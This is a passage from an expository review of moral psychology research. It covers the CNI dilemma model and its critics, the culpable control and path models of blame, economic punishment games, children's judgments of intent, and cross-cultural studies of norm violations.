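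P(inaction) = (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I*

If the virus causes only cramps, the consequences also favour inaction, so *C* adds to the total. The table shows the total for each of the four versions when *C* = 0.3, *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.5.

| Choice | Norm | Benefits of acting | P(inaction) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug; virus is deadly to others | Forbids it | Exceed costs | (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.525 |
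| Give the drug; virus causes cramps | Forbids it | Below costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)*N* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.825 |
| Send her home; virus causes cramps | Requires it | Exceed costs | (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.175 |
| Send her home; virus is deadly to others | Requires it | Below costs | *C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)*I* | 0.475 |

Researchers work backward from the answers to the three numbers. In this example, worse consequences raise inaction by 0.3 under either norm, so *C* = 0.3. Changing the norm while the benefits exceed the costs lowers inaction by 0.35, and dividing that by 1 − *C* gives *N* = 0.5. The remaining 0.175 determines *I*. Real answers never fit exactly, so researchers use the values that fit best.

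In their review of the model's findings, *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) report that people with more psychopathic traits score lower on all three measures, so their willingness to sacrifice someone does not reflect greater concern for the people it would save. They also report that scores for *C* and *N* are fairly stable over a month (correlations of .81 and .84), while scores for *I* are much less stable (.41).

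The *N* score also predicts some behaviour outside the dilemmas. In two studies, participants guessed the results of 70 coin tosses and reported their own success, so they could easily cheat. In one study the most successful could win $50, and in the other each correct guess earned ten cents for a charity. Those with higher *N* scores cheated less in both. Those with higher *C* scores did not cheat more for the charity, which suggests that they would not break just any rule for the greater good.

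Reflection seems to make people more responsive to norms. People who score higher on tests of cognitive reflection tend to have higher *N* scores, and Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2024), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, report that thinking about reasons before answering has the same effect. Haidt's interviews suggest that norms work mainly through unreflective feeling, but reflection should hardly strengthen norms if they were only gut reactions that people rationalise afterwards.

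### Whether the model measures norms

Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, dispute the model's division between norms and inaction. "First, do no harm" is a moral rule, and anyone who follows it will usually prefer inaction in a dilemma where acting hurts someone. They argue that a preference for inaction would then be a way of following norms, so it makes no sense to measure the two as alternatives. Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020), in *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, largely accept this, conceding that the names of the measures can mislead and that *I*, the measure of preference for inaction, may partly capture respect for a norm. They still measure the two separately because a person who always refrains from acting behaves differently from one who refrains when a norm forbids an act and acts when a norm requires it.

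Baron and Goodwin also doubt that the two kinds of norm are equally strong. In one of the original dilemmas, a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs, and in its counterpart the surgeon could stop a colleague from doing so. The norm against killing the patient is surely stronger than the norm requiring intervention.

Suppose that *C* is 0.3 and that a person has no general preference between action and inaction, so her true *I* is 0.5. She follows prohibitions with probability 0.7 but duties to act with probability only 0.3. In the table's order, her probabilities of inaction in the four versions are 0.595, 0.895, 0.245 and 0.545. The standard model fits these figures perfectly with *N* = 0.5 and *I* = 0.7. She therefore appears to prefer inaction, although she only takes prohibitions more seriously than duties. Gawronski and colleagues reply that the model is meant to record such an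 asymmetry in the *I* score. That is consistent, but it means that a high *I* cannot show a preference for inaction separate from norms.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, whose work Gawronski and Ng discuss, tried to test the assumption of equal strength. The original method does not allow this, so they let participants skip dilemmas and added a fourth measure for skipping. In two studies, norms that required action had a stronger effect than norms that forbade it. Gawronski and Ng find this implausible, since many studies show that people judge harm by action more severely than the same harm by inaction. They suspect that the option to skip distorted the answers. Dilemmas in which norm and consequences conflicted accounted for 74 per cent of skips. This is a fair criticism of the new method, but it leaves the old assumption untested, and Gawronski and Ng agree that the worry about that assumption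 should be taken seriously.

Baron and Goodwin's most damaging evidence is that participants did not always understand the stories as intended. In half of the versions, the norm and the consequences are meant to favour the same choice, yet in one of the original studies about three answers in ten went against both. Baron and Goodwin gave 100 people five sets of stories, including the one about the student, and asked what the person should do, which option had the better outcome and whether a moral rule favoured either. In the student's case, 26 per cent chose to act when both considerations were meant to oppose it, and 40 per cent chose not to act when both were meant to favour it. Based on participants' own judgments of the norms and outcomes, the figures were only 7 and 9 per cent. Some had thought of other solutions, such as flying in specialists from the student's home country.

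These answers also need caution because participants said what should be done before they described the rules and outcomes. Baron and Goodwin suspect that some adjusted their descriptions to remove any conflict with their choice. Gawronski and colleagues make a more general reply, which Gawronski and Ng develop. The model describes how answers change when the story changes, and does not assume that anyone consciously thinks about norms. *N* measures whether people refrain from actions that directly cause harm and take actions that directly prevent it, whatever they are thinking.

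That defends the model as a description but somewhat weakens it as evidence about norms. Someone who knew no norms, but cared more about the student in front of her than about distant strangers, could give the same answers that *N* records. She would be responding to an outcome, namely what happens to the nearest victim. To show that a *norm* influences people, researchers still have to change the rule while keeping both the near and the distant harm the same.

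One also cannot compare *C* with *N* to find out which matters more. The model puts consequences first, but Gawronski and Ng acknowledge that this order is arbitrary and that another would fit equally well. If norms came first, the probabilities in the table would give *N* = 0.35 and *C* = 0.46, and the same answers would make the person look more responsive to consequences than to norms. Comparisons between groups are safer. When Gawronski and colleagues reanalysed the data from the 2017 paper with norms first, all the original results held.

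### Letting someone jump the queue

In these dilemmas, breaking a norm usually means killing someone or letting someone die. Everyday rules are easier to set aside, and people often agree on when to do so. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the rule against cutting in line. Their stories are set in a deli, an airport, a bathroom queue and a classroom. In one, a diabetic customer urgently needs sugar. In another, someone at the back of the bathroom queue thinks he left his jacket inside. In a third, a customer finds that an apple they have already bought is rotten.

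*When to Make Exceptions* (2022) describes stories that varied in how long the person would hold up the line, how badly off he would be if he had to wait, and whether cutting would defeat the function of the line. A line shares out a service among people who each wait for it. Someone who only wants his jacket is not asking for that service, and the customer with the rotten apple has already waited but did not get what he waited for. Neither takes a turn he has not earned, though both break the rule as most people would state it.

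Awad and colleagues found that no simple rule explained how their 403 participants judged cutting in line. A rule that people may cut in if they are not asking for the main service does not distinguish an airport passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes from one whose flight leaves in three hours, because both want the same service. Need did not explain every judgment either, since some participants would let a person cut in even though they thought he would gain little from it.

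People therefore seem to have some idea of a rule's purpose as well as its wording, and they use that idea in cases that nobody mentioned when they learned the rule. The expected outcome also matters, but at an earlier point than in the stories of moral luck, because people use the likely good and bad effects to decide whether someone may break the rule at all.

People sometimes reject an exception to a rule even though it would do no damage. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment*, studied the objection "What if everybody did that?" In their main story, people who fish in the same lake can buy a powerful new hook. The fish will survive if a few people use it, but not if many do. Participants thought it less acceptable for one man to use the hook when many others also wanted to than when few did, although the fish were safe in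 both cases. They were judging him by what would happen if everyone who wanted to use the hook felt free to.

A dog owner who lets his dog off the leash in an empty playground at six in the morning can argue that there are no children for the rule to protect and that no harm will result. Whether his neighbours accept this may depend on how many of them would like to do the same. The playground stays safe if he is the only early riser, but if thirty other owners would follow him with equally good excuses, dogs will soon be running loose when the first children arrive. A researcher who asked people in the town only whether they expect owners to use a leash would miss this difference and wrongly predict that they blame him equally in both cases.

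## Experiments that follow a judgment as it forms

Most of the experiments described so far recorded only people's final ratings. If a mother at the playground blames the owner of a loose dog, she may have noticed the missing leash, worked out that he took it off himself, and then blamed him. Or she may have been furious the moment her daughter fell, and thought of the leash only when someone asked her why she blamed him. Either way, she would give the same rating and the same reason. To tell the two apart, researchers have to study the judgment as people make it. They can record what people ask, how they respond to new facts, and how long they take.

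### The culpable control model

Alicke's culpable control model, published in 2000, is the main rival to the path model. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, by Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, describes blame in this model as a hypothesis that people form as soon as they witness a harmful or offensive act. It arises from *spontaneous evaluations*, which are quick positive or negative reactions to the people involved, their actions and the results. Emotion usually, but not always, accompanies these reactions. People can reduce their blame on further thought, but this is harder than blaming. For example, a hiker who gets a branch in the face is angry for a moment, then realises that the man in front did not know she was so close. Alicke and colleagues think a bias towards blame makes sense, because it is usually safer to suspect a harmless person than to trust a dangerous one.

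The model also includes evidence, in the form of three kinds of control:

- *Behaviour control*: whether the person acted purposely and knowingly. Someone who breaks a vase during an epileptic seizure did not.
- *Causal control*: how much the person contributed to the outcome, compared with other causes.
- *Outcome control*: whether the consequences came about in the way the person wanted or foresaw.

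These are close to the questions observers ask in the path model. According to Alicke and colleagues, evidence about control determines blame when observers don't react strongly to the event. When they do react strongly, they interpret the evidence to support the blame they already favour, or require less evidence before they blame. Alicke calls this *blame validation*.

The path model also allows for early reactions. Malle suggests that people form an initial level of blame from their evaluation of the event and the seriousness of the violated norm, then consider justifications and preventability. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) accepted that people may rely on default assumptions, skip steps or reason towards a conclusion they want. In both theories, judgment therefore starts with a quick negative response, but the theories disagree about how often that response distorts the later steps.

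### Evidence that blame distorts the facts

Alicke's story of the speeding driver with cocaine to hide is one of several in which a bad motive affects judgments that it seemingly should not affect. In a more recent study that Alicke and colleagues describe, Joan secretly puts a sedative in her friend's drink before a job interview. In one version, the interviewer prefers calm people and Joan wants to help. In the other, the interviewer prefers energetic people and Joan wants to ruin her friend's chances. In both versions, the friend has an allergic reaction that Joan could not have foreseen and becomes very ill. Participants attributed more intent and blame for the illness to Joan when she meant to ruin the interview.

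The path model does not easily explain this result, because Joan's motive has no bearing on whether she could have foreseen the allergy. A defender could say that participants thought a woman willing to sabotage her friend would also have welcomed the illness. That might explain the ratings of intent, but wanting an outcome is not the same as causing it on purpose.

The order in which people learn facts and make judgments also matters. In a study by Alicke and Zell, people blamed an unlikeable person more than a likeable one for the same harm, but the difference was smaller if they heard about extenuating circumstances before they heard about the person's character. Alicke, Davis and Pezzo asked some participants to judge a defendant's legal responsibility for negligent homicide before evaluating the facts. These participants saw the facts as stronger evidence of guilt than those who evaluated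 the facts first. Because the researchers controlled which judgment came first, this is better evidence than a correlation that people who have already given a verdict may read the facts in its favour. The study does not show that they would have reached a verdict first if nobody had asked for it.

Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, argues that the culpable control model is hard to refute because any pattern of correlations would fit it. In the model, early reactions can affect blame both directly and through judgments of cause and mental state, and blame can in turn affect those judgments. Guglielmo therefore treats the direct effect as the fair test. In four studies about a homeowner who kills an intruder, the indirect effect of the outcome on blame, through perceived negligence, averaged *r* = .42 and was significant every time. The direct effect averaged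 .17 and was significant in only one study.

This counts against the idea that blame usually bypasses the evidence. But people who want to blame the homeowner could do so by exaggerating his negligence, and their bias would then appear as an indirect effect. Correlations can help to show whether people judge negligence or blame first, but only if the outcome affects just the first judgment, which then affects the second. The outcome should then correlate more strongly with the first judgment. Suppose that the outcome affects negligence ratings (*r* = .5), and only those ratings affect blame (*r* = .6). The outcome should then correlate .5 × .6 = .30 with blame. If people instead blame first and adjust negligence to match, with the same two correlations, the outcome should correlate .5 with blame and .30 with negligence. However, ratings contain error, so if people report blame more consistently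 than negligence, blame can appear to come first when it does not.

Alicke and colleagues admit that in their own results, judgments of cause or intention sometimes mediate blame and sometimes do not. They also acknowledge that people may change these judgments only when a researcher asks about them, in which case the evidence would have little to do with the original blame.

Guglielmo thinks early information affects later judgments mainly because it is informative. A driver with cocaine to hide may seem more reckless than one with a present to hide, and people may take this into account when they judge the accident. Similarly, Rule 404(b) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets prosecutors use a defendant's other misdeeds to show motive, intent or knowledge, but not to show that he has a bad character and so probably committed the crime.

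People also draw conclusions from violations they have no reason to condemn. In a variant of Knobe's chairman story that Guglielmo discusses, a company's programme has a side effect that either breaks a Nazi law, which is a good result, or complies with it, which is a bad one. Eighty-one per cent of participants said the executive intentionally brought about the good result, but only 30 per cent said this of the bad one. If dislike of a bad outcome drove judgments of intention, more participants should have called the bad result intentional. Participants can hardly have wanted to blame a man for breaking a Nazi law, so they probably inferred from the violation that he had meant to break it.

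### What people ask and how they revise

Researchers can observe part of the process by giving people too little information to judge and letting them ask for more. Guglielmo and Malle (2017) did this in the three studies of *Information-Acquisition Processes in Moral Judgments of Blame*. After learning of a negative event, participants chose what to learn next from a limited set of options in one study and asked open-ended questions in another. The third study added time pressure. Participants were most likely to seek information in the order of the path model, from cause to intention to either reasons or preventability, and they were quickest when they did so, even under time pressure.

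The finding fits the path model well, but the order may come partly from the logic of the questions. Asking why the owner set his dog on a child makes sense only after learning that he did it on purpose. Someone who was just curious about the incident would probably ask in the same order. Alicke describes blame as a hypothesis, and someone who already suspected the owner and was looking for proof might also ask in that order. The studies show that people want the information they need according to the path model, but they cannot show that people have no opinion about blame until they get it.

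Monroe and Malle (2017) found that people judge an intentional violation by the person's reasons for it and an unintentional one by whether the person could have prevented it, as the path model predicts.

In 2019 Monroe and Malle reported a series of experiments in which people judged blame, received a new fact and judged again. If people first decide to blame and then defend that decision, facts that count against the agent should change their judgments more than excuses do. Their later judgments should also stay too close to the first, an effect called anchoring. For example, a mother who has already blamed a dog's owner heavily and then learns that a stranger cut the leash should go on blaming him more than a mother who knew about the stranger from the start. Monroe and Malle found that participants revised blame both up and down as the facts changed. According to Malle, the participants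 showed no discernible anchoring effect, although anchoring is common in other kinds of judgment.

People also make finer distinctions than a general dislike of the agent would explain. Malle cites work in which participants blamed someone who wanted to violate a norm more than someone who only thought about it, and blamed someone who intended to violate it even more. These differences remained after accounting for how negatively participants evaluated each person in general.

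These results are easier to reconcile with Alicke's actual view than with a stronger version in which excuses come too late to matter. In his model, evidence determines blame when people have no strong reaction, and people reading short stories about strangers may often have none. In the study of the unlikeable person, people had a reason to dislike him before they heard his excuses. Whether people revise blame fairly may depend on how much they dislike the person they are judging.

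### What response times show

Malle gathers several measurements of how quickly people respond to moral violations. The table lists them with the kind of response that researchers measured.

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| First electrical signs in the brain that something is bad | 300–600 ms |
| Change in facial muscles | Within 1,000 ms |
| Deciding whether a word names a morally wrong action | 555 ms on average |
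| Conscious judgment that something is bad | About 1,600 ms |
| Judgment of blame | About 1,600 ms |
| Updated judgment of blame after a new fact | About 2.5 s |

Both theories predict that people start evaluating an event before they blame someone, so the apparent sequence in the table, with evaluation in half a second and blame a second later, doesn't favor either theory. The early brain response may not be moral, since it could just distinguish unpleasant things from pleasant ones. The times also come from different tasks, so subtracting one from another doesn't show how long a mental step takes. An electrode detects a response before the person has reported anything, while the time for a judgment of blame includes the time needed to choose an answer.

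Conscious judgments of badness took about as long as judgments of blame. Alicke's spontaneous evaluations could still come earlier, because people need not be aware of them. People who judged blame in 1.6 seconds may still have considered cause and intention, since a sentence such as "he kicked the dog" conveys both at once.

Fast responses show that people can recognise some violations with little thought, though not very accurately. In the word task, almost 80 per cent of people could respond in under 500 ms on average. At that speed, they called 32 per cent of the neutral actions wrong and missed 30 per cent of the wrong ones. When they had up to 800 ms, these errors fell to 10 and 12 per cent. People who judge that fast will therefore often need to correct themselves.

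Emotion does not clearly come before judgment either. Malle reports that people seem to judge that something is bad faster than they can say what they feel about it. But they may have the feeling before they can name it, and the culpable control model does not require emotion. By contrast, *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* presents behavioural and neural evidence that emotion leads people to see bad consequences as intentional. If so, at least one step of the path model depends partly on how people feel about the result, though they may not yet have decided whom to blame.

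The table has no entry for norm judgments because Malle lists their speed as unknown. He assumes that people at least implicitly compare an event with their norms before they make any of the other judgments. That is plausible, since nobody can recognise "stealing" as wrong without knowing a rule about property. But the timings do not show that people notice a violation before they start to blame. To test this, researchers would have to measure when the same people recognise a norm violation, first evaluate the event and assign blame, while also tracking what they infer about cause and intention. Malle calls for a similar study to test Alicke's model, but without the separate measure of norms.

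### Political opponents and distraction

In the sixth study of their 2019 paper, Monroe and Malle found that excuses lowered blame less when the person who violated a norm was a political opponent. This looks like blame validation. It also fits their idea that communities demand good grounds for blame, because a person who unfairly blames an outsider is less likely to face objections from her own side.

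Participants might also have believed opponents' excuses less. Someone who thinks the other party's supporters are dishonest has a reason, though perhaps a bad one, to doubt an opponent who says he didn't know. Researchers could separate these explanations by having a neutral witness confirm the excuse. If participants accepted that it was true and still reduced their blame less for opponents, distrust could not explain the difference.

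Cognitive load means giving people a second task, such as remembering a long number, while they judge. If it made them harsher about accidents, that would show that excusing people takes effort, but it would not decide between the theories, because both can accept this. Alicke holds that blame is automatic and mitigation takes effort, so distracted people should be harsher. The path model can predict the same thing. To excuse the owner of a dog whose leash broke, an observer has to consider whether he should have prevented the accident and whether he could have. If distraction stops her before she gets that far, she will blame him too much without having wanted to.

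Adding cognitive load to an updating experiment is more informative. If distraction makes people process less, they should make less use of all new information, including facts that make the agent look worse. If they neglected only the excuses, that would favour Alicke. Monroe and Malle ran such an experiment in the fifth study of their 2019 paper. Participants under load still revised blame by degrees, and lowered it as readily as they raised it. This counts against Alicke's claim that mitigating blame is harder than assigning it. It also agrees with Guglielmo and Malle's third study, in which time pressure did not change the order in which people asked questions.

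### Whether people need to expect questions

Malle suggests that people weigh evidence carefully partly because others may demand that they justify their blame, a hypothesis that *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* develops. In most experiments, people rate blame and never have to defend their ratings, yet these experiments provide the main evidence that people revise blame in an orderly way. If people were careful only when they expected someone to question them, they would be careless in these experiments.

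People may have learned the habit from years of having to justify themselves, and keep to it when nobody is listening. The social explanation could then still be right, but it would be harder to test. The study of political opponents doesn't resolve this, because it varied whom participants judged, not whether they expected to explain their judgments. A direct test would tell half of the participants that they will have to defend their ratings to someone whose politics they do not know. If this made them accept an opponent's excuses as readily as an ally's, it would show that expecting to explain a judgment affects it.

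Kupfer offers a broader explanation, in which people give more or less weight to mental states depending on the benefits and drawbacks in the situation. One drawback would be having to defend an accusation. Another is the effort of finding out what an opponent intended, which may bring little benefit to a person who expects never to deal with him again.

Current evidence suggests that people ask about cause and intention in an orderly way whether or not they expect to have to give reasons for their judgment. They do so even under time pressure, partly because the questions build on each other. They are less reliably fair in how they use the answers, and may accept an excuse for a stranger but reject the same excuse for someone they dislike. Pressure to give reasons seems more likely to change how fairly they use the answers than to change the order of their questions.

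## Games, public places, children and different societies

In most of the studies so far, participants judged invented people and gave up nothing by being harsh. Economists instead have people play games for real money, in which players can cut one another's earnings, sometimes at their own expense. These games measure punishment, so they are only indirect evidence about blame, but researchers can control exactly who ends up with what.

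### Bystanders who pay to punish

Players who punish someone for cheating them may only want revenge. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Third-party punishment and social norms* (2004), therefore let someone who had lost nothing do the punishing. One student in Zurich had 100 points, worth real money, and could give up to 50 of them to a second student, who had none. A third student watched and could spend up to 50 points of his own to punish the first, who lost three points for every point spent. They played once, anonymously.

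About 60 per cent of the 22 bystanders spent points to punish gifts below 50, though a bystander who cared only about money would have spent none. When the first student gave nothing, bystanders spent 14 points on average, which took 42 from him. He lost about 8.4 points for every 10 he held back, so giving less still left him slightly better off.

Fehr and Fischbacher expected this pattern if people hold a norm of equal sharing. But a stingy gift also leaves the giver rich, the other student with nothing, and the bystander poorer than the giver. Someone who dislikes inequality, whatever its cause, might pay to reduce it.

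Their second game separates the two explanations a little better. Two players each had 10 points, which they could keep or hand to each other, and the experimenter tripled any points that changed hands. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, like the dog owners' choice about leashes. Of 24 bystanders, 46 per cent punished a player who kept his points when his partner had handed hers over, but only 21 per cent did so when she had kept hers too. People therefore seem to treat keeping one's points as a serious violation mainly when the other player cooperates, although it also does more damage in that case.

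Outcomes do less to explain why 21 per cent of bystanders punished players when both had kept their points. Those players ended up equal to each other and poorer than the bystander, so he had no inequality between them to correct and no reason to envy them. Taking more points from them also did nothing to restore what they had lost by not cooperating. These bystanders were few and spent little, but they seem to have paid to enforce a norm.

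Fehr and Fischbacher also found that victims punished more heavily than bystanders. In a version of the sharing game where recipients could punish, the first student lost about 13.6 points for every 10 he held back if the recipient punished him, but only about 6.2 if a bystander did. They point out that a victim's urge to retaliate may have nothing to do with norms, and they regard bystanders as the better guide to what people think others ought to do.

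### The same two dollars

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, kept the outcome the same and varied what else a player could have done. They used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. The proposer had only two options, one of which was always to keep 8 and offer 2 (written 8/2). Responders rejected the 8/2 offer at different rates depending on the proposer's other option, which they should not do if they care only about the result. When the other option was to keep all 10, just 9 per cent rejected it.

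Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the games with 50 psychology students. A computer made the offers, but the students believed they came from other students. The table shows the students' rejection rates and how kind the 8/2 offer should seem under two economic models.

| The proposer's other option | Rejected 8/2 | Kindness, reference-value model | Kindness, intention-factor model |
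|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 60% | −1.5 | −6 |
| 2/8 | 42% | −3 | −6ε |
| 10/0 | 18% | +1 | −6ε |
| None | 14% | 0 | −6ε |

*Reciprocity models revisited* (Hinz, Nicklisch and Sommer, 2024) sets out both models. In the reference-value model, kindness is the amount offered minus the midpoint between the most and the least that the proposer could have offered. If he offers 2 when the alternative was 5/5, the midpoint is 3.5 and the kindness is −1.5. The intention-factor model multiplies the inequality of the offer, 2 − 8 = −6, by a number for how deliberate the inequality was. That number is 1 if the proposer could have offered more without ending up behind the responder. It is ε, a value between 0 and 1, if he had no way to offer more or if offering more would have put him as far behind as he is now ahead. The value of ε represents how much the responder minds an inequality that nobody chose.

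Neither column matches the rejections. Under the first model, 8/2 is worst when the alternative was 2/8, but people rejected it most when the alternative was an even split. Under the second, the last three games are equivalent, but people rejected 8/2 much more often when the alternative was 2/8 than in the other two. Hinz and colleagues ran twelve games of this kind online with almost 500 people and also found that each model fits only partly. The intention-factor model did well in their games with two options but poorly in those with four.

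The percentages fit better with the path model's distinction between what someone could have done and what he should have done. A proposer whose alternative was 10/0, or who had no alternative, could not have offered more. One who passed over an even split could have, and most people would say he should have. One whose alternative was 2/8 could have offered more only by taking the smaller share himself, and responders seem to have disagreed about whether he owed them that. This is an after-the-fact interpretation based on rejections, not on anyone's stated view of what the proposer owed.

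In a further experiment with 45 people, Güney and Newell took the choice away from the proposer, so responders could not read any intention into the offer. The gap between the game with an even split and the game with 10/0 shrank from 42 percentage points to 22. The remaining gap suggests that people feel worse about getting two dollars when they could have got five, even if nobody is responsible for the difference.

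When people played repeatedly and could build a reputation, they rejected an average of 49 per cent of the 8/2 offers that the proposer had no way to avoid, compared with 14 per cent in the single anonymous game. The average is a rough guide, because the rate varied between 17 and 74 per cent from round to round. Still, many responders were willing to punish a blameless proposer when they expected to deal with him again.

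### Punishing a roll of the dice

In these games the proposer gets the division he picks, so no division is accidental. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) added accidents by having a player choose one of three dice and roll it to divide $10. On the selfish die, a roll of 1 to 4 gave her everything, a 5 split the money evenly and a 6 gave it all to the other player. The second die usually split the money evenly and the third usually gave it all to the other player, but each could also produce the other two results.

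The other player could raise or lower her earnings by up to $9, at no cost to himself. He committed in advance to a response for each of the nine combinations of die and result. Both players knew that the experimenter would carry out the response in only one game in ten, so the first player had little reason to fear punishment. If she chose the fair die, he could therefore believe that she meant to be fair.

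A selfish result cost the player who rolled the die $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die cost her only $1.47 compared with the fair one. Of the 30 responders, 11 based their decisions on the result alone, 14 on both the result and the die, and none on the die alone. The other five gave $9 whatever happened. The responders understood the odds. When the researchers asked them to guess which die she would roll, 28 of the 30 explained their guess by the die's most likely result.

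Part of the $4.29 was an attempt to even things up. In another version, the first player had to roll a single die on which all three results were equally likely. Responders still deducted $2.17 for a selfish result, although she had made no choice. They deducted the other $2.12 only when she had some control over the result. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people hold someone with partial control accountable for what happens, whether or not she intended it.

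This is the strongest evidence so far that outcomes count in their own right. A player who rolls the fair die has chosen fairly, but loses money if it lands badly. Hidden carelessness can hardly explain this, because both players knew the odds. Unlike the drowning in the bath, a bad roll gave the responder no new information about how risky the other player's choice had been.

This evidence still concerns punishment by the person who lost the money, and Fehr and Fischbacher's victims punished about twice as hard as their bystanders. Cushman and colleagues reply that responders lost just as much in the version without control, so their own loss cannot explain the extra $2.12. That reply works only if people get just as angry about a loss when they have nobody to be angry with. Responders also paid nothing to punish, and they did not have to say whether the unlucky player was to blame.

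Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish bad results to teach the other person to avoid them, which is worth doing if she has some control over the results and they will meet again. The players in their game would not meet again, but they may have carried the habit over from ordinary life. If that is right, taking money from an unlucky player need not mean thinking worse of her. *To Punish or to Leave* describes a later dice game in which some responders could punish or reward the roller, and others decided whether to play the next round with her or with someone new. The researchers predicted that punishment would depend on both the die she chose and the result, but that the choice of partner would depend only on the die, because a person's intentions are the better guide to how she will behave next time. They concluded that the two responses involve different mental processes.

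### Strangers in a subway station

Punishing a stranger usually carries some risk. Kupfer notes that blame and punishment can provoke retaliation, and a passenger who rebukes a man for littering does not know how he will react. In field studies, it is also hard to tell whether someone who speaks up in public cares about the norm or wants to impress the people watching. This difficulty led Fehr and Fischbacher to work in the laboratory.

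Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) studied norm enforcement in the main subway station in Athens, where so many people pass through that a good reputation matters little. In *Norm enforcement in the city*, they report that their assistants openly broke one of two norms, either by littering or by standing on the side of the escalator meant for walking. Some passengers rebuked them, but most did nothing. Passengers enforced the littering rule less often than the escalator rule, although the littering rule was better known.

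If people simply punished violations, littering should have drawn more rebukes than blocking an escalator, because the rule against littering is better known. One possible reason it didn't is that a blocked escalator holds up the person behind, who has something to gain by complaining, whereas litter bothers everyone a little. Many who walked past may also have blamed the litterer privately.

### Children and the puppet's mistake

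Young children openly object when someone breaks the rules of a game, even if the rules are arbitrary. In *The sources of normativity*, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game with arbitrary rules. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. Children protested, criticised the puppet or tried to teach it the right way. They did so less when the puppet performed the same action in a setting where it broke no rule. Both age groups made this distinction, though the three-year-olds objected more explicitly.

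The example of the boxer's punch needed this kind of comparison, and nobody gets hurt in either case. But a child who corrects a puppet may only be helping it to play, and correction is milder than blame.

The same young children seem much less sophisticated when they judge damage. Piaget found that they considered it worse to make a large ink stain by accident than a small one on purpose, while older children thought the opposite. Later researchers confirmed the change but disagreed about its cause. Children may just get better at working out what others think, or they may acquire a new idea of what makes an act wrong.

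In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) tested two explanations for why children's moral judgments change with age. They studied 293 children aged four to eight at a science museum in Boston. In one pair of stories, Jack throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror, while Cliff aims at the mirror but the ball lands in the box. After each story, children said whether the boy was "bad" and "naughty", and whether he should be punished. If children only become better at reading minds, their answers about naughtiness and punishment should change together as they grow older. If they acquire a new idea of wrongness, their answers about naughtiness should change first.

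In the first answer each child gave, 34 per cent of those asked about naughtiness called the boy who caused an accident naughty, but 53 per cent of those asked about punishment wanted him punished. For the boy whose attempt failed, the figures were 77 and 56 per cent. Like adults, children rely more on the outcome when they judge punishment than when they judge naughtiness. Four-year-olds did not yet make this distinction. Cushman and colleagues measured it by adding the gap between the two figures for accidents to the gap for attempts. The total was 26 percentage points at age five and 46 at age eight.

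They also conclude that intent affects children's judgments of naughtiness first, and that this then limits how much children want to punish. That fits Cushman's two-process model. They inferred the order statistically by comparing children of different ages, and did not follow the same children over time. The evidence from the four-year-olds is the weakest, because Cushman and colleagues had to discard 28 per cent of their responses for getting the facts of the story wrong. In a preliminary test, most of the mistakes came from children who said a boy had not wanted to break a mirror when he had.

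Children's judgments also depended on whether they heard a story first or second. In first stories, older children condemned accidents less than younger ones did, but children of all ages condemned failed attempts about equally. In those answers, the willingness to excuse changes with age. In second stories, age affected only judgments of attempts. Cushman and colleagues trust the first answers more, because the second may reflect a comparison between the boys.

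Kupfer offers another explanation for why young children focus on outcomes. They may think that people should take care not to break things, and so treat most accidents as carelessness. Children do judge accidents more harshly when the person took too little care. People over 60 also condemn accidents more than younger adults do, and they infer more negligence. On this account, a child who wants Jack punished is applying a strict norm about throwing balls near mirrors. That may be part of the answer, but children were more willing to punish Jack than to call him naughty, so some of them seem to have thought he should be punished for breaking the mirror even though he had not been bad.

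### How much intentions count elsewhere

Most of these adults and children lived in wealthy Western countries. Kupfer reports that Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared ten communities and found that people in Los Angeles and rural Ukraine gave more weight to a wrongdoer's state of mind than people in eight small-scale societies did. Those eight societies have dense kinship ties and a strong sense of the group. The difference was one of degree, because judgments also varied with context within every community.

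Anthropologists have described Pacific societies whose members believe that nobody can truly know another person's thoughts. People there reportedly settle disputes by considering what someone did and what resulted. Kupfer gives two reasons why this might suit a community. First, people who cannot choose whom they live and work with gain less from finding out who means well. Second, when two groups might fight, it is safer to agree that one man caused another's death than to argue over whether it was murder. People in societies with strong kinship ties can still care about motives, however. Turkana cattle raiders openly discuss whether a deserter acted from cowardice before they punish him.

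These findings count against the view that people everywhere give intention the weight it has in the path model. They count less against the claim that blame begins with a violation, because people who take little notice of intentions may still be judging the violation rather than the outcome. For example, a man can break a food taboo without knowing it and without harming anyone. Researchers used to think that people largely ignored intent when they judged taboos about food and sex. But according to Kupfer, when later studies made intent equally clear in every story, it mattered as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, even in Iran, where purity is an important value.

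Communities also differ in how they think people should respond to a violation. Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked more than 20,000 people to rate breaches and the responses to them. In every society, the less appropriate people considered the behaviour, the more appropriate they thought it was to confront, shun or gossip about the person responsible. Societies that disapproved more of physical confrontation and shunning were more accepting of gossip. So a visitor who saw nobody rebuke the owner of a loose dog could be wrong to conclude that the town had no leash rule. The samples were not representative, though, and the ratings show what people consider proper, which may differ from what they do.

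### Strict liability and the first bite

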